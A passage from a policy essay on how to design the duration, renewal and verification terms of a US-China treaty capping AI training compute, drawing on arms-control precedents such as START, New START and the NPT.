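Most of the difficulty comes from tying the cap's level to its survival, so that a disagreement about the level puts the whole cap at risk. Drafters could instead have the cap continue until the parties replace it, with its level changing on dates and by amounts set in the original text. The parties could agree on a different level at any time, but the schedule would apply if they didn't.

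Scheduled changes to a cap and automatic renewal both have precedents. START I's ceilings for 1997, 1999 and 2001 took effect one after another without another decision or vote. Italy proposed automatic renewal in the 1960s, during the negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty would run for a set number of years and then renew for the same period, except for states that withdrew on six months' notice. According to *Networked Nonproliferation*, a book on the treaty's extension, Switzerland had argued that a commitment without end was hardly conceivable in a field changing as fast as nuclear science, and Italy's delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, warned against imprisoning future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst.

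The table shows how much effective compute a cap of 10^26 operations would allow after five years if the parties agreed on nothing new, as a multiple of what it allowed at the start.

| Rule in the treaty | If algorithms improve 3 times a year | If 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cap lapses at a fixed date | No cap | No cap |
| Cap continues unchanged | 243 | 7,776 |
| Cap continues, divided by 3 each year | 1 | 32 |
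| Cap continues, divided by 6 each year | 1/32 | 1 |

Even a schedule based on the wrong rate keeps the cap's effect much closer to its original level than a fixed number does. But the schedule can tighten the cap too much. If the cap is divided by 6 each year while algorithms improve only threefold, after five years developers would be limited to models far weaker than the treaty was meant to allow.

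Drafters could instead have a joint technical body measure the rate each year and adjust the number to match. This would be more accurate if both sides were honest. But developers keep their best algorithms secret, so each government would have to reveal its own companies' methods or ask the other to trust its figures, and a government that wanted a looser cap would have a reason to report slow progress. A fixed schedule would be less accurate, but neither side could manipulate it.

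Under a fixed cap, the government that wants to keep the original level of restraint has to persuade the other to lower the number, whereas under a cap that falls on a schedule, the government that wants more room has to ask for it and offer something in return. A government that expected to want more room would therefore resist the schedule from the start. Fearon's argument suggests that a hybrid meant to last would be the slowest to negotiate.

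The cap cannot be cut indefinitely, because each cut requires inspectors to find smaller computing projects. Sixteen H100s would take about ten months to perform the 4.1 × 10^23 operations allowed after five years at the slower rate. At the faster rate the cap would be 1.3 × 10^22, which the same chips could exceed in ten days. A rule that monitored only larger groups of chips would miss such a run. Eventually the parties would have to monitor equipment that small firms and universities use, or accept that limiting operations no longer worked. A duration clause can help a compute cap last until then, but it cannot delay that point much.

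### Short renewable terms

A cap could instead run for one or two years at a time, and the parties could reset the number at each renewal. At the slower rate, effective compute would grow 9-fold during a two-year term, compared with 243-fold in five years. The first agreement would probably be easier to reach, because neither side would risk much on a two-year deal. If Koremenos is right, a short term would also let governments try out terms they distrust.

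Each renewal is a chance for the cap to lapse. A cap with two-year terms would need four renewals to last ten years, and a cap with five-year terms would need one. If each renewal independently had a 90 per cent chance of success, the first cap would have about a 66 per cent chance of lasting ten years without a break, and the second a 90 per cent chance. The 90 per cent figure is illustrative, and a frequent renewal that became routine might be safer than one every five years. Renewals would also not be independent, because a serious crisis between Washington and Beijing could last through more than one of them.

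Two years is also very little time to negotiate a new cap. New START took nearly that long from the negotiators' first meeting to its entry into force, even with START I to copy from. Officials would either start the next round almost as soon as they had finished the last, or renew the old number because they had no time to agree on a better one. If they kept renewing it, a short term would freeze the cap just as a long extension would, and the cap could lapse at each renewal.

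A short term seems more promising as a trial. The cap could run for perhaps two years and then continue by default with a schedule of cuts, unless either government ended it by objecting by a set date. This is close to Koremenos's sequence of a finite agreement followed by a lasting one. The trial would show both governments whether the inspections worked before either was committed for longer. They would still have to agree on the schedule at the outset, so the trial would shorten the bargaining less than an ordinary two-year deal would.

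### Separate terms for limits and inspections

START I's inspections were due to end three years before SORT's limit applied, and New START's ceilings outlasted its inspections by almost six years. Both times the governments were left with a limit they could not check. An AI treaty could avoid this by giving verification a longer term than the cap. Registers of large data centres, rights of inspection and records of chip sales might continue indefinitely, while the level of the cap had its own schedule or end date.

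If the cap then lapsed, each government would still know roughly what the other was building, so it would be less likely to assume the worst. Restoring the cap would also be easier, since negotiators would not have to rebuild the inspections or argue about the starting point. They would know more about how the cap had worked, which would help them renegotiate it.

But governments have usually accepted inspectors in return for limits on the other side. Russia was glad to be rid of the American monitors at Votkinsk when START I lapsed, and in 2025 it offered to keep New START's ceilings without any inspections. Inspectors may also learn more than the treaty intends, and AI inspectors would be working near algorithms worth billions. Fearon quotes Nikita Khrushchev, who told an American who denied that inspectors would spy that they were like a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese, and that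 nobody could stop the mouse from taking it.

Governments are more likely to accept a modest version, in which inspections continue for a fixed time after the cap ends, perhaps two years, and cover only what inspectors need to estimate total operations, such as the number of chips and how much electricity they use. They might see it as insurance against a gap they did not want. In 2009, such a provision would have let American and Russian inspectors keep working until New START took effect.

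### Does the notice period make the term irrelevant?

If a party can withdraw on twelve months' notice, a cap without an end date legally guarantees only twelve months of limits, so arguing over the cap's length and renewal may seem pointless.

The term still matters for a government that is neither committed to the limits nor determined to escape them, because letting a treaty expire is politically easier than giving notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended New START but never withdrew from it, and the ceilings ended only when the treaty expired. A notice requirement does little to stop a government set on leaving, as the United States showed when it withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

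Drafters can set a longer legal minimum. The Paris Agreement barred parties from giving notice of withdrawal during its first three years, and then required another year's wait. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments, continues to cover existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves. An AI treaty could similarly bar withdrawal during the trial term or keep inspections in force for a year after a withdrawal. A government could still break either rule, but a breach would give the other parties a clearer reason to respond than a lawful exit would.

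### Does automatic renewal entrench a bad rule?

A cap that continues by default may also stay in force when the reasons for it no longer hold. The number could turn out to be so low that it holds back useful research without improving safety, or so high that it prevents nothing. If changing it required both governments' consent, the one that benefited from the mistake could block any correction. Critics of the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made the related complaint that countries without nuclear weapons had given up their only chance to make demands.

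This objection is hard to reconcile with the one about notice. If either party can leave within a year, automatic renewal cannot hold it to a rule it finds intolerable. The rules most likely to become entrenched are those a government would change if it could but would not leave the treaty over, such as a cap somewhat too tight for one side.

A lapse clause would remove good rules as easily as bad ones. Drafters can instead let the scheduled cuts expire while keeping the cap itself. The treaty might require both governments to confirm the schedule every two years. If either declined, the cap would stay at its current level until they agreed, and larger runs would remain banned. Either government could then stop further cuts if the schedule had proved too strict.

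If either government withheld its confirmation, the cap would begin to loosen again, by a factor of 3 or 6 a year at the assumed rates. Drafters who feared this more than an overly strict cap could let the cuts continue unless both governments agreed to stop them. The choice depends on which mistake they think would be harder to correct. Companies could resume research that an overly strict cap had delayed, but tightening an overly loose cap might not help once someone had built a dangerous model under it.
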